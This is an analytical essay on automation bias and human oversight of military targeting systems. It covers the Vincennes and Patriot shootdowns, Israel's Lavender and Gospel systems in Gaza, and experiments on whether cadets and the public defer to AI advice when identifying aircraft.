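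The mistake on the Vincennes began with a machine reading that the officers accepted too readily. The display showed contradicting information, but they listened to colleagues and left it unread, or perhaps, as in some of the laboratory experiments, looked at it without taking it in. Aegis gave no advice that the aircraft was harmless, and there is no sign that anyone read the altitude and decided that the computer was wrong, so the case is less like algorithm aversion than it first seems.

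Some people on the Sides were more doubtful. Two of them judged from the altitude and transponder code that the aircraft was carrying pilgrims. They remembered telling a superior, who did not recall it. The captain of the Sides decided the aircraft was no threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship. He had less to fear and was not fighting gunboats. The captain of the Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. In that time, one of his guns jammed and the ship turned so sharply that equipment fell from the desks.

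### The Tornado

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the batteries were there to shoot down ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but a crew could fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

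Late on 22 March 2003, two RAF Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent from about 18,000 feet, a Patriot battery's computer displayed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an IFF signal and got no answer. With about a minute to decide, they fired at the Tornado and killed both airmen aboard.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) traces the misclassification to the criteria the Patriot computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles. They were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, and were so broad that an aircraft descending towards its own airfield could meet them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on Iraq's known weapons. One criterion was the lack of an IFF response. The Tornado's IFF had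 a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning, so the crew had no reason to use the procedure for aircraft with broken IFF.

Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The drills covered generic threats, but not the particular threats from Iraq or how to recognise false alarms. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed.

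The battery had limited access to information from other units that might have saved the aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see activity across the wider airspace, which would have made it easier to recognise a flight returning to base. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely, although a power failure might have stopped the Tornado from responding in Mode 1 as well.

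The crew's trust in the computer therefore explains only part of the failure. They made the one check available at the console, and the result matched the computer's, but this was weak confirmation because the computer had already treated the missing IFF response as evidence of a missile. US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The organisation had largely determined the crew's decision by training them to fire within a minute, giving them over-broad criteria and leaving them without a data link.

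### The F/A-18

Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and hit the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. About a week later, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy F/A-18 pilot who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004).

By then commanders had tried to add a human check. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the fullest account, batteries stayed in automatic mode after the Tornado incident but kept their launchers on standby. The computer could select a target but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which gave people time to check the target again. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of Patriot crews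 after the war.

Radar interference then produced a false track, which the computer classified as a ballistic missile. Ding explains that Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when they stood close together and followed the same aircraft. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters told them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only for them to prepare, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor used its own seeker for the final approach and, with no ballistic missile to find, homed in on the F/A-18.

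The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. He was trying to keep the decision to fire in human hands, so his mistake differs from trusting a classification too much. The safeguard failed because it depended on everyone remembering what the order would do in automatic mode.

An Army board later decided that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley regards the board's judgement as hindsight. If the operators could see the evidence in the seconds after launch, they relied too much on the computer's track, but they did not ignore it if analysts only pieced it together afterwards.

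Accounts also differ on how much the crews decided. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the false target. That would fit the British description of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had a minute to decide and launched the missile themselves. According to Hawley, the computer fired on the F/A-18 without a separate decision to shoot.

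### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

Patriot performed well in 2003 against ballistic missiles, its intended targets. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, with eight successes and one probable success.

Coalition aircraft, however, flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. With some 60 batteries in the field, Patriot radars may have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny chance of misclassification each time could lead to a shootdown. The two fatal errors amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, but Patriot fired in only 11 engagements, and nearly one in five of those hit a friendly aircraft.

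A crew could easily have overestimated how reliable Patriot was when it recommended firing. It tracked friendly aircraft for hours without recommending a shot. That was little evidence of how often a recommendation to fire would be right, which depends on how many real missiles there are among the aircraft. In a heavy missile attack, nearly every such recommendation would be right, and firing quickly would save lives. The Defense Science Board concluded that a largely automatic procedure, with operators trained to trust the software, suited that kind of attack but was poorly suited to the war they were fighting.

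### Faults that people knew about

The Army already knew such errors were possible. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Hawley worked on studies that found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft. According to one of the contractor's engineers, the mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few other objects could cause confusion. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among friendly and civilian aircraft. In its first instructions for Patriot, the Army therefore told crews not to use automatic mode.

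That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which came too fast for people to manage each step. The Army considered the results a triumph, but Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft during the war. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the risks of automated air defence and urged caution on the people who developed Patriot and its training, but in his words he "got nowhere". The Army later staffed its crews with less experienced people and shortened their training. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

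The reputation that encouraged this was in dispute. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public argument in which two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disputed the Army's official studies. Nobody disputed one failure, in which a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a timing error built up in the software of a Patriot battery that had run too long without a restart. Ding notes that specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

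Favourable reports in 2003 repeated the pattern. In *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group in Washington, pointed out that Patriot had faced missiles that were slower and easier to hit than Scuds. It had also failed against low-flying cruise missiles. Missing a real threat is the opposite error to shooting down friendly aircraft, and is easy to overlook beside the shootdowns.

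The clearest documented warning was the poor performance of Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, in many training exercises before the war. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that this had never led to a lasting fix. Ding adds that Patriot's operators knew well that it had trouble telling friend from foe, as did pilots, who feared flying near it because its radars so often locked on to them. He lists mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, the error that killed the Tornado's crew, among the known risks. Hawley says operational tests between the two wars produced some of the same kinds of incident, though he describes the tests only in general terms.

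The warnings reached engineers, trainers, testers and some of the people in the field. They had much less effect on what new operators learned, because training did not cover false alarms. Ding blames the Army's procurement process, in which users gave their views too late for anyone to change the design affordably. An earlier congressional audit had found that the Army was moving Patriot into production despite major problems in tests. The IFF fault may have been especially easy to leave unfixed because it involved equipment on other services' aircraft as well as the Army's own, so no single office could repair it.

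### How strong is the case for misplaced trust?

When the Army asked Hawley's laboratory for help in 2004, the general in charge of air-defence training wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that alertness was only part of the problem. Crews had acted on a widespread but mistaken belief that the system was reliable, and nobody had prepared them to supervise it. Their training consisted largely of rote drills, so they handled unusual situations as poorly as the software did. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

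Hawley had predicted trouble in 1992, so he had some reason to see the events of 2003 as confirmation. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both support him on the training, and a senior technical investigator told him that everything that happened had been predicted in the 1992 paper. The evidence that crews trusted Patriot too much is less direct. It comes from what instructors taught and observers saw, and includes no test of how often crews caught false tracks before the war. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to act, received no IFF response and believed a missile was about to hit them, so they might have fired even with only moderate trust in the computer.

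Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult cases so that they learn when to trust Patriot and when to check it more closely. He does not want them to be suspicious all the time, because operators who hold an automated system back during a mass missile attack may be overwhelmed. The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators how to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017 it had not lengthened the courses much, and crews in tests of new Patriot software were still making similar errors, particularly when events departed from the script.

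### The Army, the Navy and the benefit of the doubt

Kahn and colleagues compare Aegis and Patriot to show how organisations shape reliance on machines. Both systems can identify tracks automatically, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire without human action if set to do so. The Army favoured automatic operation and taught crews to trust it. The Navy gave several qualified sailors a part in identifying each track, even when the computer could do it alone, and warned them that the equipment might be faulty. On this view, the Patriot crews' error is what one would expect from too much faith in a machine, while the Vincennes crew's error fits too much faith in people.

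The officer who "reacted to people" fits that description well, but other evidence fits it less well. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it cannot show what the Vincennes crew had learned. The false F-14 identification also began with an IFF reading that sailors believed, which does not suggest scepticism about equipment. Three shootdowns are too few to compare two services, especially without knowing how often Navy crews correctly overruled a false classification or Army crews avoided harm by trusting a correct one.

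On the Vincennes, involving more people did not add checks on the target's identity. In the final two minutes, one operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request radar guidance for the missiles, while the officer who had to authorise it repeatedly pressed the wrong keys. Each of these launch steps was a chance to stop, but none required anyone to recheck the target's altitude.

Despite this contrast, both services were more likely to target an aircraft that failed to prove itself friendly. Patriot's computer treated the Tornado's lack of an IFF response as evidence that it was a missile. American ships in the Gulf had local orders to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", and the airliner's failure to answer radio warnings then counted against it. The Navy manual warns that IFF equipment may fail, but still instructs crews who are short of time and have no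 correct response to assume that the contact is an enemy. A crew's doubts about the equipment therefore do not protect a civilian aircraft if the rule is to treat doubtful contacts as hostile.

Commanders changed those rules after both failures. General Crist ordered the instruction about aircraft from Iran corrected. In 2003 the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, went much further and barred Patriot crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to get permission, so the restriction in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot would have had to stop, so nobody found out what harm the restriction might have caused the troops Patriot was protecting.

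## Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Patriot crews learned in training to trust their computer, whereas Israeli intelligence officers say that commanders in the Gaza war had staff check a sample of an AI system's output, judged the result good enough, and told analysts to accept the rest. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny this. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous officers, official statements and a few public remarks by commanders. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that people without privileged access can hardly determine exactly what role such a system played in a particular use of force.

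The war began after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240 on 7 October 2023. By 10 November the Israeli army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza. That was more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014, according to *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026).

### People and buildings

According to six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the war, Lavender gives almost all of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100. The score is for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The officers' accounts appear in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by Abraham (2024) for the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The developers trained Lavender on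 data about known members, and it looks for the same features in everyone else. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phone number or address could raise a score, according to *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation based on interviews with more than a dozen people.

The computer scientist Rainer Rehak has analysed Lavender with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock. In an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), he describes its method as positive-unlabelled learning. The developers start with a few confirmed militants and a large population whose status is unconfirmed. The program scores each person by how closely they resemble the confirmed militants, and someone then chooses the score above which a person becomes a potential target. Without a set of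 confirmed civilians, the developers could not easily tell from the training data how often Lavender would flag a civilian, so they needed a separate check.

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other physical objects as targets. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the IDF (2024) explains that Gospel combines data from separate sources and suggests objects that an analyst should investigate for links to an armed group. The Washington Post reported that Gospel relies on hundreds of predictive algorithms. One image-recognition program searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. Aviv Kohavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that analysts produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza before Gospel, and that Gospel produced 100 a day. The Post also describes Gospel as an umbrella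 system that takes in other programs' estimates, so the division between systems for people and systems for buildings may be less clear in practice.

*Lavender and Gospel* quotes an IDF statement that gave the goal as a "complete match" between Gospel's recommendation and a person's identification. Such a match is reassuring only if the person judges independently, because an analyst who had stopped checking would agree with Gospel every time.

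The information reviewers saw depended on their rank and on the target. An analyst could open a recommendation to see the information behind it, according to the Post, but reports to senior commanders did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from a human source's. One former official doubted that the people writing the reports always knew which findings came from an algorithm. Commanders who did not know when they were relying on the system could not adjust their trust to its track record.

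Abraham's sources described a much less thorough review for low-ranking suspects flagged by Lavender. The officer checked that the target was a man, for instance by listening to the person's voice. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant that Lavender had probably made a mistake. The check could not detect when Lavender had wrongly flagged a civilian man.

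### The sample and the order

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and analysts built the case against each one by hand. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, many of whom Israeli intelligence had never routinely tracked.

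Lavender was at first an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, +972 Magazine reported, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. The army then approved its sweeping use. Officers had to treat Lavender's flags more or less as orders and did not have to examine the intelligence behind them.

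Four of the six sources said that Lavender had flagged some 37,000 people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that was the peak. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and felt he had "zero added value as a human". The army usually struck the flagged men at home. Two sources said that in the first weeks it allowed a strike on a low-ranking militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. If Lavender flagged someone wrongly, the strike could therefore kill a household that had no militant in it.

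Checking a random sample by hand was a sensible start, and better than relying on a system's reputation, as the US Army did with Patriot after 1991. But the result could justify relying on the system only to the extent that the check had tested it.

### What the 90% measured

The check covered only people Lavender had already flagged, so it estimated precision, the share of flags that are correct. It could not show how many militants the system missed, and it did not test whether officers would notice a wrong flag, which matters most when a person is supposed to be the safeguard.

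The sources also described the standard for a correct identification in two ways. In the account of the sample, Lavender was right if the person was affiliated with Hamas. B. took the remaining 10% to be people who were not in the military wing at all. These standards differ because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers. The IDF's own rules allow attacks on members of an organised armed group and on people taking a direct part in hostilities, and a civil servant is neither. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, some of them civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a flagged policeman as correct.

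The reviewers who checked the sample were also making judgements from intelligence files. They knew Lavender had selected the people they were checking, though it is unclear whether they knew its scores. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists sometimes gave up a correct estimate after seeing a machine's. The reviewers could likewise have deferred to Lavender in doubtful cases, which would have inflated the 90% figure.

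Even when Lavender flagged the right man, someone still had to link him to a phone and a house. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home. It is unclear whether the sample counted such cases as errors. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a target came home, but the attack could follow hours later. In one case that Abraham recounts, the target was at home at 8 p.m., but by the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., with two other families inside, he had moved to another house.

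Software also estimated how many civilians were in a house. It took the number of residents registered there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left, so a house of ten in a half-empty neighbourhood counted as five people. The sources said that the army did not watch the houses to check the estimate. One recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there together.

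### Lower thresholds and a changing population

B. said that the army lowered its threshold for attack on days when it had too few targets. At times it also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Either change would probably make the 90% figure out of date, because people with lower scores resemble the known militants less. The following figures are invented.

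| Score | People flagged | Militants | Wrongly flagged | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 15,000 | 13,500 | 1,500 | 90% |
| 80 to 89 | 22,000 | 13,200 | 8,800 | 60% |
| All flagged | 37,000 | 26,700 | 10,300 | 72% |

A check of the first group would correctly give an accuracy of 90%. If the army then lowered the threshold from 90 to 80, it would have nearly seven times as many wrong flags, but the officers would still remember the 90% accuracy figure.

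A rough comparison suggests that something like this may have happened. Before the war, according to The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), the US and Israel estimated that Hamas's military wing had about 25,000 to 30,000 members. If 90% of Lavender's 37,000 flags were correct, the list would have included 33,300 militants. If there were only 30,000, at most 81% of the flags could have been correct, even if Lavender had found every militant. The comparison is not conclusive, because the list also included members of Islamic Jihad and the estimates of Hamas's size were uncertain. The gap would also shrink if the 90% included Hamas affiliates outside its military wing, but then the figure would not show that those affiliates were lawful targets.

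The population also changed. The war displaced almost everyone in Gaza, and one of Abraham's sources said that people change phones all the time in war. Frequent changes of phone and address were among the features that raised a score, so fleeing could have made civilians look more like militants. Strikes also removed people from the top of the list; B. said that the army finished its targets very quickly. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender, adjusted the algorithm in the first weeks. Those adjustments may have accounted for some of these changes. But a changed algorithm needs a new check, and Abraham did not report that the sample was repeated after the thresholds moved.

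### Ten per cent of 37,000

If one flag in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 contained 3,700 people who should not have been on it. The multiplication is simple, but it needs several assumptions:

- The error rate in the whole list was the same as in the sample, even if the threshold had changed in between.
- The staff who checked the sample were right about who belonged to Hamas.
- An error meant someone outside the military wing, as B. understood it, and not only someone with no tie to Hamas.
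- The 37,000 formed one list at one time. B. said the number changed constantly, so the total number of people ever flagged could be higher.

The figure of 3,700 is also not an estimate of deaths, and the number of civilians killed in these strikes could be well above or below it. The army did not strike everyone on the list. One officer said that when an attack fell through, they moved on because another 36,000 people were waiting, and another said that a junior target in a high-rise was not worth an expensive bomb. But many of those killed were relatives and neighbours whom Lavender had never flagged.

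### The military's account

The IDF replied that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and is not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. In its response to the Guardian, it added that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

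The IDF's fuller explanation, issued in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, describes several stages. An analyst considers a suggestion from Gospel, examines its basis and any other relevant information, and decides whether the object qualifies as a military target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve that decision. An operational commander, advised by other professionals, then decides whether to strike and must weigh the expected harm to civilians from that particular strike. The IDF says neither system may be the sole basis for a target. It calls reports that the systems select targets autonomously or are used for unlawful strikes "completely false".

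Much of the IDF's account can be true without contradicting the officers. They did not claim that Lavender launched attacks by itself, and the IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. But the two sides contradict each other on whether analysts had to examine each target independently and whether Lavender predicts who is a militant.

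The evidence favours the officers' account that Lavender makes predictions. Three people familiar with the systems told the Post that Lavender scores people by how likely they are to be members of a militant group. In a 2023 lecture, of which +972 Magazine obtained footage, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by how closely they resemble known militants. He said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. He did not name the machine, but a database that only stored records would not need a threshold.

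### Seconds or hours

The Post's investigation, published in December 2024, described more variation in the reviews. Around 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre in the early days, and they took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender. Before the war, two pieces of intelligence from human sources had to support a Lavender prediction. The army cut this to one at the outset, and in the Gaza division some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male. This person thought halving the work was acceptable in war, but "the problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work".

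*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites this investigation in a footnote arguing that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". The paper argues that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

The Post's findings show that 20 seconds was not the standard review throughout the army, but they do not show that B. was wrong about his own work, and the account of a male-only check closely matches his. The range of three minutes to five hours covers both systems, so it does not show how long the review of a low-ranking suspect usually took. The 20-second figure comes from one officer. Abraham said in a later +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, that he wants at least three sources for a serious claim based only on testimony.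 Several of his sources did support the broader point that the sex check was the only supervision for junior targets.

Abraham's sources disagreed about how long this lasted. One told him that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came two weeks into the war. Another said that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the list expanded to everyone Lavender had marked. In the podcast, Abraham said it lasted many months.

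The second part of the footnote, on command policy, is stronger, and Abraham's own reporting supports it with accounts of officers who knew that Lavender could be wrong. One source told him that the army treated mistakes "statistically" and that the protocol let officers proceed without knowing whether a particular flag was right, because the results were acceptable overall. Another source defended this, arguing that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time and that the army had to live with the machine's margin of error.

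### Complacency, policy and haste

Deliberate acceptance of error is the explanation best supported by the public record. Officers described a known error rate, an approval based on it and a relaxed rule on corroboration, and two separate investigations reached similar conclusions. Some of the anonymous sources may have spoken to both, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the witnesses were known. If the accounts are accurate, Jovchevski and colleagues are right to attribute many of these deaths to wrongful use rather than automation bias.

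Trust in Lavender still helped shape the policy. B. said officers checked more at first, then checked only the target's sex after finding that Lavender was right most of the time. "It has proven itself," he told Abraham. He also trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said the machine's coldness made the work easier. The students in the simulator who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions. B.'s remark about coldness resembles that attitude, but one officer's recollection cannot show how common the attitude was.

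After the approval, officers also had little chance to find out that they trusted Lavender too much. In previous wars, Israeli intelligence had checked after a strike whether the target was dead and how many civilians had been killed. Abraham's sources said that the army dropped these checks for junior militants to save time, so they often did not know whether the man they had aimed at was dead, let alone whether he had been a militant. The 90% figure could therefore stay unchanged however many strikes were wrong.

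There is much less evidence of individual complacency, where an analyst has the time and information to check but stops doing so. The soldiers who attacked without any corroboration might be an example if the rule still required one source, but they might also have been following a local order. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) summarises two experiments, with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, that even found a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice. However, B. said his commander shouted at him for more targets, and the participants in the experiments were under no such pressure.

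Much of the time pressure came from a demand for speed. According to an Israeli newspaper account that Ben Daniel cites, the chief of staff told the cabinet two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and learned that the army did not have that many approved targets. Ben Daniel, who regards the campaign as genocide, argues that the wish for destruction came first and that AI supplied the means. Even if his argument is only partly right, the demand for targets was higher than the existing procedure could meet.

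Longer reviews were possible. If B. handled 60 flags a day at 20 seconds each, he spent only 20 minutes a day on them. If the 300 soldiers at the target centre had divided all 37,000 flags and spent half an hour on each, they would have needed about 62 hours per person, or a week of long shifts. Five hours per flag would have taken each soldier more than 600 hours, and they also had to vet Gospel's output. Fully investigating everyone flagged would therefore have been too slow for the pace commanders wanted, but that does not explain why a man targeted in his family home got only a 20-second review.

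More testimony has appeared since, including *Naza*, a 2026 documentary directed by Abraham and Rachel Szor in which soldiers describe the army's methods. Woodcock and Rehak conclude that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of international law, though they rely partly on the same journalism for their facts. Neither the army nor its critics appear to have published the sample check, the threshold at which staff carried it out, or the order that followed. An investigator with those documents, and logs of what officers opened before approving a target, could establish how much of the missing scrutiny was due to policy rather than habit.

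## Experiments with cadets, soldiers and the public

Nobody orders participants in an experiment to accept a machine's advice, so if they follow it when it is wrong, the cause is how they treat the machine. The evidence from Gaza leaves unclear whether that was the cause there. Several research groups have given members of the public, officer cadets and serving soldiers tasks that resemble targeting. Participants deferred to AI in some of these experiments and resisted it in others.

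### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five aircraft, with no time limit and feedback on each answer. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more, with some features partly or fully hidden.

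After most answers, an adviser gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, how much testing and training it had supposedly undergone, and whether its advice was correct. The eight combinations came up about equally often, so roughly half of the advice was wrong. On a question with two possible answers, such advice is no more accurate than chance, but nobody told the participants this.

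Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected this to depend on how much people knew about AI. People who know nothing about AI may distrust it, those who know a little may overestimate their understanding (the Dunning–Kruger effect), and those who know a lot may have learned AI's limits. To test this, they scored each participant's AI background from 0 to 1, combining experience with AI tools and programming, familiarity with the subject, and a short quiz.

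The results followed the expected curve. People with the lowest scores switched after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16% at the top of the scale. For familiarity alone, the peak was sharper, with rates of 19%, 29% and 22% at the same three points.

The downward part of the curve is less certain than the upward part, because few participants had much AI background. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of the 9,016 people in the final sample got full marks on the quiz. AI background was also not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the curve.

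Switching alone does not show automation bias, because a participant who switches after correct advice has used the adviser well. Horowitz and Kahn also checked whether switches improved the answer, which is closer to a measure of calibrated trust. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the switches by those with the least AI background corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. This suggests that the people with the most AI background were better at telling good advice from bad.

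Many participants could barely do the task. Participants identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses little by accepting another opinion. Participants who got every practice aircraft right switched their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Participants also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

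### Cadets at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn's next experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), casts doubt on their earlier argument that the public could stand in for military personnel. They had seen no reason to expect the two groups to differ at identifying aircraft. Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who are training to become Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in May 2025, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

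To measure errors, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

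The second and fourth rows describe the same kind of error, but their percentages differ by a factor of about two because they have different denominators. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice. That would give about 524 rounds with AI advice for the cadets and 1,560 for the public, close to the totals in the first row. So those totals seem to include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. If half the rounds had wrong advice, the cadets followed it in 20 of about 258, or 8%, and the public in 143 of about 796, or 18%.

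The last row comes from a regression on 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. Its estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% are the more useful ones for targeting because they indicate how likely a person checking a false recommendation is to accept it. Both are uncertain, especially for the cadets, whose true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 12%.

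Kahn and colleagues call the third row algorithm aversion, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The measure is too broad to support that conclusion, because it counts everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, apparently including those whose answer was already right. If about 258 of the cadets' rounds had correct advice, 229 refusals would mean that they rejected almost 90% of it. It is much more likely that many already agreed with the adviser, since cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. Kahn and colleagues say that they selected cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but that would have left only about half as many rounds. They acknowledge that someone may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine.

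The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is more solid. Wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right. If the cadets' first answers were right more often, as their practice scores suggest, they had more chances to be misled.

The reason the cadets did better is less clear. The young members of the public identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, about what guessing would produce. A cadet who has seen that the wing tips are the wrong shape has a reason to overrule the adviser that someone guessing lacks. A gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but those scores are a rough measure of skill because they are based on only five aircraft.

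Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets' trust better calibrated, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets scored higher than the public on AI background, 0.41 against 0.25 on a revised version of the scale. But in the regression, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who followed wrong advice. If knowledge of AI explains the gap in calibration, the survey's measure of that knowledge did not capture the effect. Other differences between the groups could also matter. The cadets were American and mostly male, while the public came from nine countries and was mostly female. Cadets who expect to use such systems in war may also have tried harder.

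The cadets were also surveyed in 2025, three years after the public, by which time chatbots had made AI's mistakes familiar to many people. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, whereas the public clearly agreed. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point holds for recognising the aircraft, but judging the adviser is different, because the words "AI algorithm" may have meant something different to a student in 2025. Surveying cadets and civilians in the same month would settle whether the timing explains the difference.

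### A "tested" adviser

One description of the adviser said that it "has undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", while the other said it was still being tested and trained to do so. The cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when they read the first description and 4.6% when they read the second. These rates cover both human and AI advisers, and which type the cadets had made little difference. The paper's summary table gives a higher overall rate of switching than its text, so the ratio between the two rates is more informative than the exact percentages.

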